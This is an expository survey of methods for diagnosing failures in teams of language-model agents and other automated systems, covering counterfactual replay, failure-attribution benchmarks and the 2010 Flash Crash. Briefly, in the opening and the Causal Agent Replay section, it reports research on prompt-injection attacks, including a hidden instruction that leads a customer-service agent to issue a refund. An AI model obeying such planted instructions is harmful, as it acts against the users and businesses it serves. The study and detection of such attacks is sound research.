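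Counting labels over many runs does not solve the problem, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp show with a collection of agent runs in which attackers planted harmful instructions. In this collection, 84.6% of the tasks delivered the instruction through a response from an online service. The share was almost the same among runs where the attack worked, at 84.9%, so that figure does not show that service responses are a particular weakness. Service responses and local sources such as files also showed no clear difference after adjustment for the type of attack and of unsafe behaviour. The odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02.

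Their remedy is an experiment. Anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should freeze the system partway through the run, alter only the history the agent sees, and let the same agent continue. They would also accept a cheaper method if someone has validated it against such experiments. They distinguish four ways of altering the history:

| Manipulation | What changes | In the trial scheduler |
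|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Errors give way to correct content | "Waiting" becomes "waiting, lift 2 unavailable" |
| Provenance swap | The same words come from a different source | The second agent sees "waiting" as its own earlier note |
| Placebo history | Harmless content of the same length replaces the original | A routine message of equal length replaces the report |
| Counterfactual injection | An error, outdated value or summary appears where there was none | A run that ended well receives the vague report |

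The placebo is useful because a longer history alone may make agents do worse. The source of a message can also matter. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, moving identical wrong claims between a model's own thoughts and messages from users or tools changed the model's rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

Removing an error from an agent's history does not reverse the changes the error made to the world. If an agent refunds the wrong customer and an investigator deletes the refund from its history, the money is still gone. The agent then continues in a situation that could never have arisen, where the money has been paid out but its history contains no refund. To measure the error's full effect, the investigator has to restart the system from a point before the refund.

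### Whether the restored state is really the same

All of this assumes that restoring a state works. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 states from a simulated environment in which an agent called tools that failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed program chose every step, so no language model could add randomness. The researchers took a snapshot of each state, started five copies from it, and compared the copies with the live run as it continued.

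The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 at the 20% rate, although the snapshots were identical byte for byte.

The cause was the random numbers, which a computer usually takes from a long fixed sequence. The snapshot did not record the live run's position in that sequence, so the copies all started at the beginning and drew the same numbers as each other, but not the same as the live run. Once the snapshot included the position, the restored runs matched the live run in all 24 states at both failure rates. Rebuilding each state by repeating the recorded steps from the start also worked every time.

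Comparing copies with one another is therefore not enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to compare a restored, unaltered run with the live run, or with one rebuilt from the start, and to publish the measured rate of agreement. None of the agent replay methods they examined does this.

How closely the restored system must match the original depends on the question. To find out whether the original run would have ended differently, an investigator needs the same random choices and an exact match. For a comparison like the hospital's 20 runs against 20, tool failures may occur at different points, as long as they are as likely in the restored system as in the original.

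The final grade was the same in every state because the program kept retrying failed tools. An investigator who checked only outcomes would have missed the mismatch, but the mismatch may rarely matter. The experiment used no language model, so it cannot show whether one would have behaved differently after a different tool failure. A perfect match for one program also does not prove that the snapshot contains everything another agent might depend on.

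Exact repetition may be impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers. In four comparisons, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same random seed and got different answers each time. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls gave identical output.

One way round this is to record the model's answers and play them back. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built SymTrace, a tool that restarts the agent team and intercepts each request to a model or tool. Up to the suspected step, SymTrace returns the recorded answer to each request that matches the recording, and stops the replay if a request doesn't match. From the suspected step onwards, the models and tools run live. On 536 failed web tasks, this reproduced the same failure in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% when the whole task was rerun from the start.

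The remaining gap arose partly because everything after the restart point can still vary. In one case, Wikipedia accepted the original request but rejected the replayed one. Most replays also reused only two or three recorded steps. When SymTrace could reuse at least nine steps, its advantage over a fresh start grew to about 26 percentage points.

### What three methods change and accept as proof

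Several tools automate these experiments for language-model agents, but they differ in what they count as evidence.

| Method | What it alters | What it runs again | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | One decision, which the same model makes afresh | Everything after that decision, many times | A change in the outcome too large to be chance |
| CausalFlow | One step, for which a language model writes three corrections | The later steps if a program can execute them; otherwise a model predicts the outcome | Success with at least one correction |
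| DoVer | The lead agent's plan, or an instruction it gave | Everything after the edit, from a saved checkpoint | Success in two of three replays |

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) starts with the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call did the damage, but the mistake was the decision one step earlier. To find such a step, the method has the model make each decision again and measures how often the run still ends badly.

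Rerunning the system from an early step can make a harmless step look like a cause. If the agent looks up the order again, it also makes every later decision again, including the one that mattered. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which making the decision again still changes the outcome by more than chance.

The method can also force a particular action or change a tool's result, the history or the model. This matters because having the model decide again reveals only mistakes that it sometimes avoids. If it makes the same mistake every time, deciding again changes nothing, and the step does not appear to be the cause.

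Shah uses Shapley values for failures that need two mistakes. One test used an artificial three-step model in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. Those two steps should share a total of 0.91 equally, and the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and the third step about zero. All the validation used artificial models of this kind, and the method does not cover real tools with side effects.

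*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tested its method on single agents rather than teams, and found a working correction for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). In a programming benchmark, the corrected code could be run and tested. In two web-search benchmarks, the searches were not rerun, and a language model judged whether the corrected run would have succeeded. A manual check of 30 repairs from each web-search benchmark found that 90.9% and 86.2% were valid.

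The model that wrote the corrections also received the correct final answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, results fell by 21 percentage points on one web benchmark and by 6 on the other. Some of the corrections may therefore have worked by adding new information rather than by removing a mistake.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is designed for teams with a lead agent. Such a team often makes a plan, fails, and makes another, so one log can contain several attempts with different mistakes. DoVer splits the log at each new plan and has a language model suggest a faulty step in each attempt. It then edits the plan or instruction and resumes the run. This turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks, 28% on another, and 49% on a set of maths problems that used different agent software.

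If editing a suspected step does not fix the run, that step may still be the cause, because the agents may not have carried out the new instruction. Ma and colleagues could confirm or reject only 30–60% of the suggestions. Even when an edit does fix the run, it does not establish which agent was at fault. In one of their examples, the lead agent told a web-browsing agent to click a button that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated without reporting the problem. Either a better instruction or a browsing agent that reported missing buttons might have made the run succeed.

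### A repair or a lucky second try

When a failed run succeeds after a change, the system may have succeeded only because it had a second attempt. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything. For 39 of the 54, at least one repeat failed, even though the model's temperature was zero, a setting meant to make its output as predictable as possible. If successful runs fail this often when repeated, some failed runs will also succeed when repeated without any change.

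They then tried to repair the 536 failures. Rerunning the task up to three times without guidance fixed 6.90%. Two popular methods that first have a model criticise the failed answer fixed fewer, 4.29% and 3.73%, so their successes are no evidence that the criticism helped. A targeted change at a step with visible symptoms fixed 20.15% in a single attempt. A change at a random step, made without information about symptoms, fixed only 3.73%. The targeted method both chose a better step and gave better instructions, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

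A re-run can produce an accepted answer while the original fault remains. In one task, the system had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The first run failed because the pages it retrieved did not contain the weather records. A plain re-run still lacked the records, but it used general historical patterns to give the accepted answer, 30%.

How often a failed run recovers by luck varies a lot between systems. Huang and colleagues restored failed runs to the point just before an error, then continued each one twice, once with the error left in and once with it corrected. In one team answering multiple-choice questions, 1.0% of the failed runs recovered with the error left in and 47.2% with it corrected. In another team, working on maths problems, the figures were 42.1% and 49.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

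The second pair of figures casts doubt on DoVer's best result, a 49% repair rate on failures from the same agent software and set of maths problems. The experiments used different failed runs and possibly different models, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but many of the runs DoVer repaired might have recovered without any repair. According to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), DoVer accepts a repair that succeeds in two of three replays. A useless repair would pass that test about 10% of the time if an unrepaired run had a 20% chance of recovering, and about 38% of the time if the chance were 42%.

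To account for continuations that succeed by chance, *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compares five continuations using each proposed repair with five "placebo" continuations, which repeat the agent's original action at the same step. When Canale and Soulis repeated the original action at randomly chosen steps, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. A method without a placebo would have counted all of those as repairs.

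The placebo has to start from the same step as the repair because the chance of recovery can change a lot between steps. In one failed run, the agent recovered in none of five placebo continuations from step 34, three of five from step 42, and one of five from step 43. A proposed repair at step 42 failed all five times, so it did worse than the placebo from that step.

Canale and Soulis also removed free text from the replacement action so that a repair could not include a plan for the rest of the task. Before each test, they checked that the restored run reproduced every earlier observation exactly. They point out that even then, a successful repair shows where a change would still have helped, which may be later than the earliest cause of the failure.

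Running 20 changed and 20 unchanged continuations for each of 100 suspected events takes 4,000 continuations. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) describes a program that reduces this number by predicting which events are worth replaying, using features such as an event's position in the flow of messages. On kinds of traces that were new to it, the program's top five picks covered 93% of the events that replay would have ranked highest, compared with 73% for a simpler formula. The predictions can shorten the list of events to test, but replay is still needed for evidence that an event was a cause.

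### When nobody can rewind the world

The hospital cannot replay the late delivery, because nobody can put the robots, the lift and the people in the corridors back where they were at 10:03. Staff could park a cleaning robot at lift 2 on another morning and send a delivery, which would be a useful test but would not recreate the original conditions. For physical systems, an investigator usually has to restore the recorded state in a simulation and continue from there.

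*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this for self-driving cars with a method called CEMA. Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes. CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates many ways the traffic could have developed. The car changes lanes in only some of these simulations. CEMA then looks for the actions of other vehicles that best predict the lane change, and separately compares the car's journey time and other goals with and without the lane change. It could answer that changing lanes saved time and, if the passenger asks why, that the vehicle in front was slow and braking.

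CEMA identified causes that agreed with experts' explanations in simulated driving scenarios, even with many vehicles present. In a user study, participants rated its explanations at least as highly as good human-written ones. The explanations also increased participants' trust in self-driving cars, though higher trust does not show that an explanation is right. CEMA relies on correlations across the simulated runs, so if two cars nearly always brake together, it has little basis for telling which of them mattered.

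*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, the successor to CEMA. AXIS needs only a simulator in which someone can override what a vehicle does, whereas CEMA needs a model that gives the probabilities of different futures. In AXIS, a language model questions the simulator in up to ten rounds. It can add or remove a vehicle, ask what would happen if a vehicle did something else at a given time, or ask what a vehicle was doing. It drafts an explanation after each answer and writes a final one at the end. In one scenario, the car changed lanes after another vehicle merged in front of it, but stayed in its lane when the language model removed that vehicle.

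The evaluation covered ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Drivers behaved sensibly in five of them and irrationally in two, and three contained hidden vehicles. Five language models answered up to three questions about each scenario, with and without the simulator. Another model, Claude 3.5, compared the explanations with an expert's and scored their correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanations to predict the car's goal and its next action from four options.

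| Model | Correctness, without → with AXIS | Goals predicted correctly | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models and goal prediction accuracy rose for four, but action prediction accuracy fell for three. With no explanation at all, the evaluator predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions, so some of the explanations did not help with these tasks. The standard errors are large, about 0.3 points for correctness and 10 percentage points for the predictions.

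The comparison also favours AXIS because, for each question, Gyevnár and colleagues report its explanation from the round that scored best for preference and correctness, while the models without the simulator had only one try. A passenger who does not know the right answer could not pick the best round. Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge that a language model is a biased judge, particularly of which explanations people would prefer, and plan a study with human participants.

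In the hospital, AXIS might miss both lift problems because each of its queries changes only one thing, and fixing one problem without the other would not have prevented the delay. The model would need a query that changed both to find the repair.

Every simulated answer also depends on how the other vehicles react. In the AXIS experiments, planning programs drove those vehicles, and the simulator could run the same programs again. On a real street, the other cars belong to other companies. Testing whether the three robotaxis in Austin would have got past one another if the Waymo had stopped edging forward requires predicting what the Zoox and the Cybercab would have done. Only their makers have the software that decides this, so anyone else has to guess from how the cars behaved in other situations.

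The hospital could ask each of the five companies to supply its real control software for the simulation, as Wang and colleagues did with a single controller. It should also run the simulation unchanged from 10:00 and check that the medicine arrives at about 10:29. If it does not, something in the simulation is wrong. A match would not show that the simulation is right about how the delivery robot boards lift 2, because the robot never boarded that lift on the morning in question.

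## How accurately programs find the responsible agent in teams of language-model agents

Replaying a long run from every suspicious step takes a lot of computation, so developers want a program that can read the trace and identify the agent responsible for the failure and the step at which it went wrong. Researchers call this task failure attribution. The program is usually a language model, called a judge. Researchers compare its answers with labels, often written by human experts. Agent accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the judge identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies exactly the right step. Step accuracy is harder to achieve because an agent may act many times in one run, but it matters more to a developer who has to decide where to start a replay.

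### Four ways to read a trace

The simplest method gives the judge the whole trace in one prompt and asks which agent made the mistake and at which step. The step-by-step method shows the judge the steps in order and asks at each one whether it is the mistake. A third method asks the judge which half of the trace contains the mistake, then divides that half in the same way until one step remains. For a trace of 30 steps, the first method takes one question, the second up to 30, and the third about five.

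The fourth way is to give the judge tools to open and search parts of the trace. *SAFARI* does this because some traces are too long for a model to process at once, and because a model attends less to each part of a very long prompt.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared all four on TraceElephant, their collection of 220 failed runs. Of these, 85 come from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, and 91 from Magentic-One, in which a lead agent called the orchestrator directs a fixed team. The other 44 come from SWE-Agent, a single programming agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components.

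| How the judge reads the trace | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy | Step accuracy without the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By halves | 38.9% | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| All at once | 62.2% | 28.1% | 22.7% |
| With search tools | 65.9% | 30.3% | 26.1% |
| With search tools and re-running | 66.7% | 33.3% | 27.6% |

In the first two columns of figures, the judge also had the correct answer to the task the team had failed. A developer investigating a real failure may not have that answer, so the last column is often more realistic.

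Halving probably does badly because the judge can't recover from a wrong choice. If it picked the right half 80% of the time, it would make five right choices in a row in 33% of runs. Re-running the system from a suspected step improved step accuracy by three percentage points. Chen and colleagues report this as a 10% improvement, which is relative to the score without re-running.

### Scores since 2025

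The field started with Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 systems, each labelled with the responsible agent and step. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

Attribution was difficult partly because the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it had received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the runs, developers could not reliably attribute the failure from such a log. TraceElephant also records each agent's inputs and instructions and the design of the system. With search tools, the full trace raised agent accuracy from 0.54 to 0.66 and step accuracy from 0.17 to 0.30. The paper's figures of 22% and 76% for these gains are relative, and the absolute increases are 12 and 13 percentage points. Leaving out only the inputs lowered step accuracy to 0.19. OpenTelemetry does not record messages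 by default, so a team that keeps this setting has neither the agents' inputs nor their outputs.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find, perhaps because a poor plan can look reasonable until a later search fails. In Magentic-One, step accuracy was 52% for mistakes in the last third of the run but only 8% for those in the first third, where most of that system's decisive mistakes occurred.

Newer models do much better on Who&When than the 2025 results suggest. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on its short logs (9 steps on average) and its long logs (29 steps). On the short logs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52% of runs, and Anthropic's Opus 5 found the right agent in 67%. On the long logs, Opus 4.8 had the best step accuracy, 39%, and Opus 5 had the best agent accuracy,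 82%. The percentages fit a test set of 63 short and 28 long logs, so 39% is 11 of 28 runs, with a rough 95% interval of 21% to 57%.

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether small models fail because they cannot detect the failing step or because they detect it but do not report it. They trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to identify the step. With the best prompt, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named the right step in 14% of the short logs, while a probe on the same model found it in 48%. To narrow this gap, which they call a "knows-but-won't-say gap", they strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the failing step and the parts that write the answer. This raised the Qwen model's score to 30% without using labels for the test logs.

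Unlike the prompted model, the probe was trained on labelled logs, which may explain some of the gap between them. A probe can also learn features that coincide with the labelled step in one benchmark but have little to do with the mistake. That risk is greatest in benchmarks whose makers planted the errors.

### When researchers plant the errors

Labelling real failures by hand is slow, and 184 runs are few. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, produce labelled failures automatically:

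1. They take a run that succeeded and replay it exactly up to a chosen step.
2. They insert an error at that step.
3. They let the system continue from there and obtain a failed run.

The label is then known because the same steps succeeded without the error. The benchmark, published in July 2026, contains 12,326 failed runs covering text, images and video, with tasks drawn from 26 existing benchmarks.

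Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the text runs from their paper, *ReCast*, and on several older collections. They trained a small program, also called ReCast, to rank the steps of a trace using a language model's internal activations. The table gives ReCast's step accuracy and that of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model they prompted without training it for the task.

| Collection | Errors | Luna, all at once | Luna, step by step | ReCast |
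|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs | Natural | 27% | 32% | 45% |
| Who&When, long logs | Natural | 18% | 19% | 33% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | Natural | 15% | 29% | 36% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | Natural | 8% | 16% | 27% |
| AFTraj-2K | Two-thirds planted | 19% | 54% | 84% |
| Who&When Pro, text | Planted | 33% | 64% | 91% |

In every row, reading the trace step by step gave better results than reading it all at once. Chen and colleagues had found the opposite on the same TraceElephant systems. They attributed their result to the length of their traces, which may be less of a problem for newer models. The two tests also differed in other ways, so neither way of reading is clearly better in general.

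The highest scores are all on planted errors. ReCast scored higher on these partly because, in the last two rows but not the first four, it was trained on runs from the same collection as the test runs. Luna had no such training, yet its step-by-step score also roughly doubled between Who&When and Who&When Pro.

Planted errors may be easier to find because they leave traces of the planting. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, built a simple classifier that scores each step using only that step's text. It therefore cannot detect contradictions between steps, such as an agent declaring a book ready to be placed after an earlier step reported that the book was not there. It still found the planted step in every run of ALFAgent, a text-game agent in the Who&When Pro benchmark, and in 95% of the runs of another system, smolagents. Three language models given the full ALFAgent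 runs found the planted step in 56–59% of them. The two systems supply more than half of the benchmark's text runs.

ALFAgent's runs have an even simpler giveaway. The system recorded the agent's reasoning up to the planted error and none after it, so choosing the last step with reasoning identifies the error 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao trained small judges on these labels, and they scored 99.7–100%. When Xu and Gao filled the empty fields after the error with plausible reasoning, the trained judges' scores fell by 31–99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, lost at most 9 points.

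On AFTraj, the word classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3%, but they succeeded on different runs. The classifier found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. Scores on natural failures are therefore the relevant ones when choosing a judge for a real system. On those failures, current step accuracy is somewhere between a quarter and a half, depending on the system and the length of the run, and ReCast's 91% is a poor guide to it.

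### Two definitions of the decisive step

A judge can also lose points because the people who wrote the labels had a different idea of what they were looking for. Who&When defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction changes the outcome. In symbols,

t₁ = min {t : correcting step t and continuing from there gives success}

Everything before step t stays as it was. TraceElephant instead looks for the point at which failure becomes inevitable:

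t₂ = min {t : every possible continuation after step t fails}

Chen and colleagues add that if a later component has the explicit job of catching a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that component misses it, and the label goes to the missed check. If one agent makes up a fact and a verifier accepts it two steps later, the agent is responsible under Who&When's definition and the verifier under TraceElephant's.

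Under the first definition, the responsible agent in the hospital would be the door controller, which closed the corridor at 10:01:00. But the definition covers only errors, and the closure may have been necessary. If it was, neither lift problem meets the definition, because correcting one alone would not have helped. The next candidate is the scheduler's check at 10:05:00, when a porter could still have arrived in time.

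The second definition points directly to the same check, provided that the scheduler had the job of catching late deliveries. Without the rule about roles, the formula would select 10:07, the last moment to send a porter, because failure became inevitable then, even though no component did anything at that time.

The first definition is more useful to a developer for finding where the trouble started, and the second for improving the safeguards. Benchmark designers should state which definition their labels follow, and a judge's prompt should use the same one. Jin and colleagues adopt the first definition as their goal but also test on TraceElephant, whose labels follow the second, which may account for some of the lower scores there.

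### When experts disagree or several steps share the blame

Even with one definition and full traces, experts often choose different steps. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between TraceElephant's annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The experts then discussed the uncertain cases and agreed on one label for each. A judge can therefore be marked wrong for an answer that one of the experts gave before the discussion. Because alpha is not a percentage of matching answers, comparing 0.64 with a step accuracy of 30% doesn't show how far the judge is from human performance.

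*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines its annotators' views, so it can accept more than one step in a run as failure-inducing. It also grades the judge's stated reason and its proposal for what the agent should have done.

Another is to measure where a run went wrong instead of asking people. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for single programming agents. They restarted failed runs from many points and counted how often the agent succeeded from each. Let V(t) be the chance of success after step t, and V(0) the chance at the start. Step t's share of the responsibility is then

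ρ(t) = (V(t − 1) − V(t)) / V(0)

In a failed run the shares add up to 1. Suppose an agent's chance of success starts at 90% and falls to 60% at one step, 20% at a second and zero at a third. The shares of the three steps are 1/3, 4/9 and 2/9. A benchmark that allows one answer would accept only the second step and mark an answer naming the first as wrong, although the agent lost a third of its initial chance of success there.

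Shen and colleagues call such a gradual loss "erosion", and a failure in which one step accounts for at least half of the loss a "cliff". They compared their measurements on 47 failed runs with the answers of four judges, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The judges named the step with the largest drop in the agent's chance of success in only 7 of 188 answers. For 66% of the steps they named, that chance was no lower after the step than before it. The two GPT-6 judges also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5 separately labelled 30 failures and gave the same answer for only 15.

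The measured step was uncertain in many runs, so 7 out of 188 may understate the judges' success. The measure also depends on how the agent usually behaves, so, like Causal Agent Replay, it misses a mistake that the agent makes in every attempt. But the judges' labels were also a poor guide to where to restart failing runs. In a calculation from the recorded results, restarting at the point chosen from the measurements raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge labelled slightly lowered it.

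Some failures have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a test of 596 failed customer-service runs that checked after every step whether the remaining correct actions could still have produced the required result. The answer changed from yes to no in only 66 runs. An agent that stops too early, for example, can leave the task recoverable to the end.

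When several agents are jointly responsible, the scoring rule matters as much as the judge. Aegis, a benchmark that asks for the complete set of faulty agents, gives partial credit. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent in every run scored 49.2% under this rule, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When they counted only exactly correct sets, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. Only the exact score is informative for the two lift problems, which the hospital would have had to fix together, because a judge that named only the cleaning robot would get partial credit for a repair that does not work.

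Judges do better when the question is coarser. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, they only had to decide whether the agent had failed or the task was defective. The best judge, which could run code to check its answer, reached an agreement score of 0.833, close to that of humans. Weaker judges tended to attribute the failure to the task and give plausible defences of the agent.

A ranked list is also more dependable than a single answer. On Captain-Agent's runs, ReCast ranked the labelled step first 36% of the time and in its top five 78% of the time. A developer could replay those five steps and test each one, which takes much less work than replaying the whole run from every step.

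### Failures that belong to no single agent

A judge that must name an agent will name one even if the fault lies elsewhere. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports 25 Magentic-One runs in which the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and the experiment script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In the existing labels, the responsible agent is the orchestrator in 4 of these runs and another agent, mostly the web browser, in the other 21. A judge earns points on these runs by naming the labelled agent.

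Faults can also occur between an agent and its tools. In an experiment in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), a judge that read each trace all at once blamed the language model for 97 of 102 failures. The trace shows the command the model wrote but not what each piece of software received, so a command that changed in transit looks like the model's mistake. If the recorder had stored the command both as sent and as received, comparing the two would show whether it had changed.

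In other cases every agent does its job, and the rule for combining their work is at fault. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) uses a team that collects five reports, two of them copies of the same news-agency story. The system should count the copies as one source. To test this rule, the researchers freeze the reports and continue the run three times: with the rule, without it, and with the rule restored. If the run fails only without the rule, the reports cannot be the cause, because they were identical each time.

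These failures are not rare. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a review, cites a study that identified 14 kinds of failure in more than 1,600 traces. According to the review, poor coordination and poor system design do as much harm as the errors of individual models.

A team could also share responsibility so widely that no agent takes it. Each agent might pass on a doubtful figure because it assumes another will check it.

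Neither definition of the decisive step works well here. If any of four agents could have stopped the failure by checking, correcting any one of them would change the outcome, so the first definition selects whichever acted first. The second selects the agent whose job was to check, but no agent had that job, which is the useful finding for a developer. In the hospital, the equivalent finding would be that no contract made the scheduler, or anyone else, responsible for noticing that a lift was not coming.

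## Investigating when the records belong to different companies

When components belong to different companies, an investigator first has to obtain the records from those companies. A well-documented example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices in which many firms' independently built trading programs reacted to one another. The two government agencies that investigated it needed almost five months, even though they had legal powers to demand records.

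### The Flash Crash

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees trading in shares. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date for a price fixed now. The E-mini is a future whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It trades on an exchange run by CME Group in Chicago. Many programs trade both E-minis and shares, so a fall in one market quickly reaches the other.

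The sequence below combines the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) with their final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Times are in New York time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | News of the European debt crisis unsettles the markets |
| 2:32 | A fund company's program starts selling 75,000 E-minis |
| Shortly before 2:40 | Two exchanges stop sending orders to a third, NYSE Arca, because its replies are slow |
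| 2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, begin selling the E-minis they have just bought |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders trade over 27,000 E-minis, mostly with one another, and end up with only about 200 more |
| 2:45:28 | CME Group's system pauses E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price recovers |
| After 2:45 | Some shares and funds trade for as little as one cent |
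| 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes |
| 3:00 | Most prices are back to normal |

The fund company wanted to protect its portfolio against further losses. According to the final report, its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time:

sales this minute = 0.09 × volume in the previous minute

This rule is reasonable if high volume means many people want to buy. But when high-frequency traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises without any new buyers. If volume rose this way from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute, the program would triple its sales from 1,800 to 5,400 a minute, just when the market was least able to absorb them.

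The final report also noted that, within the previous year, the same company had carried out a sale at least as large using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took price and time into account. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

Different interactions caused the trouble in individual shares. About 86% of securities fell by less than 10% from their 2:40 prices, but the rest fell further. The preliminary report listed several possible reasons. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares to give buyers time to arrive, but other exchanges did not, so sell orders may have moved to places with fewer buyers. Some owners had left instructions to sell if the price fell below a set level, and those sales could push prices down further. Some firms that had to quote a buying price at all times met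 the requirement with "stub quotes", offers of a cent or so that they never expected anyone to accept.

Each of these rules had a sensible purpose, or at least complied with the regulations. CME Group (2010) stated that its safeguards had "operated as designed", and nobody seems to have shown otherwise. As in the hospital, the components could all work as intended and still produce a bad outcome together.

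### What the agencies had to assemble

The CFTC and SEC reported that a few hours of trading involved thousands of products, millions of trades and hundreds of millions of data points. Trading took microseconds, but data collection was "neither standardized nor fully automated". In the E-mini alone, about 250 firms handled trades for thousands of accounts between 2:00 and 3:00.

The SEC could already request records from brokers through electronic blue sheets. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that this system covers only completed trades, so it does not show orders that traders changed or cancelled, or the route an order took between exchanges. Other sources had some of this information, but they did not always share the fields needed to join them. Exchanges and agencies also gave different times for the same event. CME Group puts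 the lowest E-mini price at 13:45:28 because it uses Chicago time, which is an hour behind New York.

The agencies published their preliminary findings after 12 days and the final report on 1 October, 148 days after the crash (SEC, 2010). The preliminary findings mainly helped narrow the search. The agencies had found no evidence of hacking, terrorism or a typing error, although they did not completely rule these out, and they had identified the trader who sold E-minis without buying any between 2:32 and 2:51.

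Even after obtaining the records, the agencies did not name that trader, because US law generally forbids them to disclose such information. The fund company was later publicly identified as Waddell & Reed.

### Facts, causes and blame

On the day the final report came out, CME Group objected to the attention given to the large order. The order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, less than 9% of the volume while it was running, and less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline. More than half of it was sold while the price was rising.

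None of this contradicts the agencies' facts. According to the final report, the program sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before the price turned and the rest, just over half, during the recovery. The disagreement was about causation, which the program's share of sales cannot settle. An order that supplies 5% of sales could make no difference, or it could use up the last willing buyers. To find out which, an investigator would have to know how the market would have behaved without the order, and the trading of 6 May could not be rerun without it.

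CME Group and the agencies also interpreted the program's 9% rule differently. CME Group described it as a way of adapting to "market liquidity", meaning the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The agencies concluded that volume is not a reliable measure of liquidity in a stressed market. The agencies have the better argument, because the high-frequency traders made 27,000 trades but bought only about 200 contracts net, which shows how far volume and liquidity can diverge.

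Economists used the exchange's own records to study the high-frequency traders. *The Flash Crash* counts only 15 of them among nearly 12,000 E-mini traders in the three days before the crash, yet they handled about a third of the volume. The records also show which side started each trade, so the economists could distinguish traders who were actively selling as prices fell from those who merely had an offer waiting. They concluded that the high-frequency traders made the fall worse but did not cause the crash. This is compatible with the agencies' account, in which the fund company's order came first.

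Other people in the industry distinguished less carefully between cause and fault. WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* reports on a conference where most participants doubted that one order was responsible. Different participants blamed a badly designed algorithm, traders who had withdrawn from the market, brokers, or greedy small investors.

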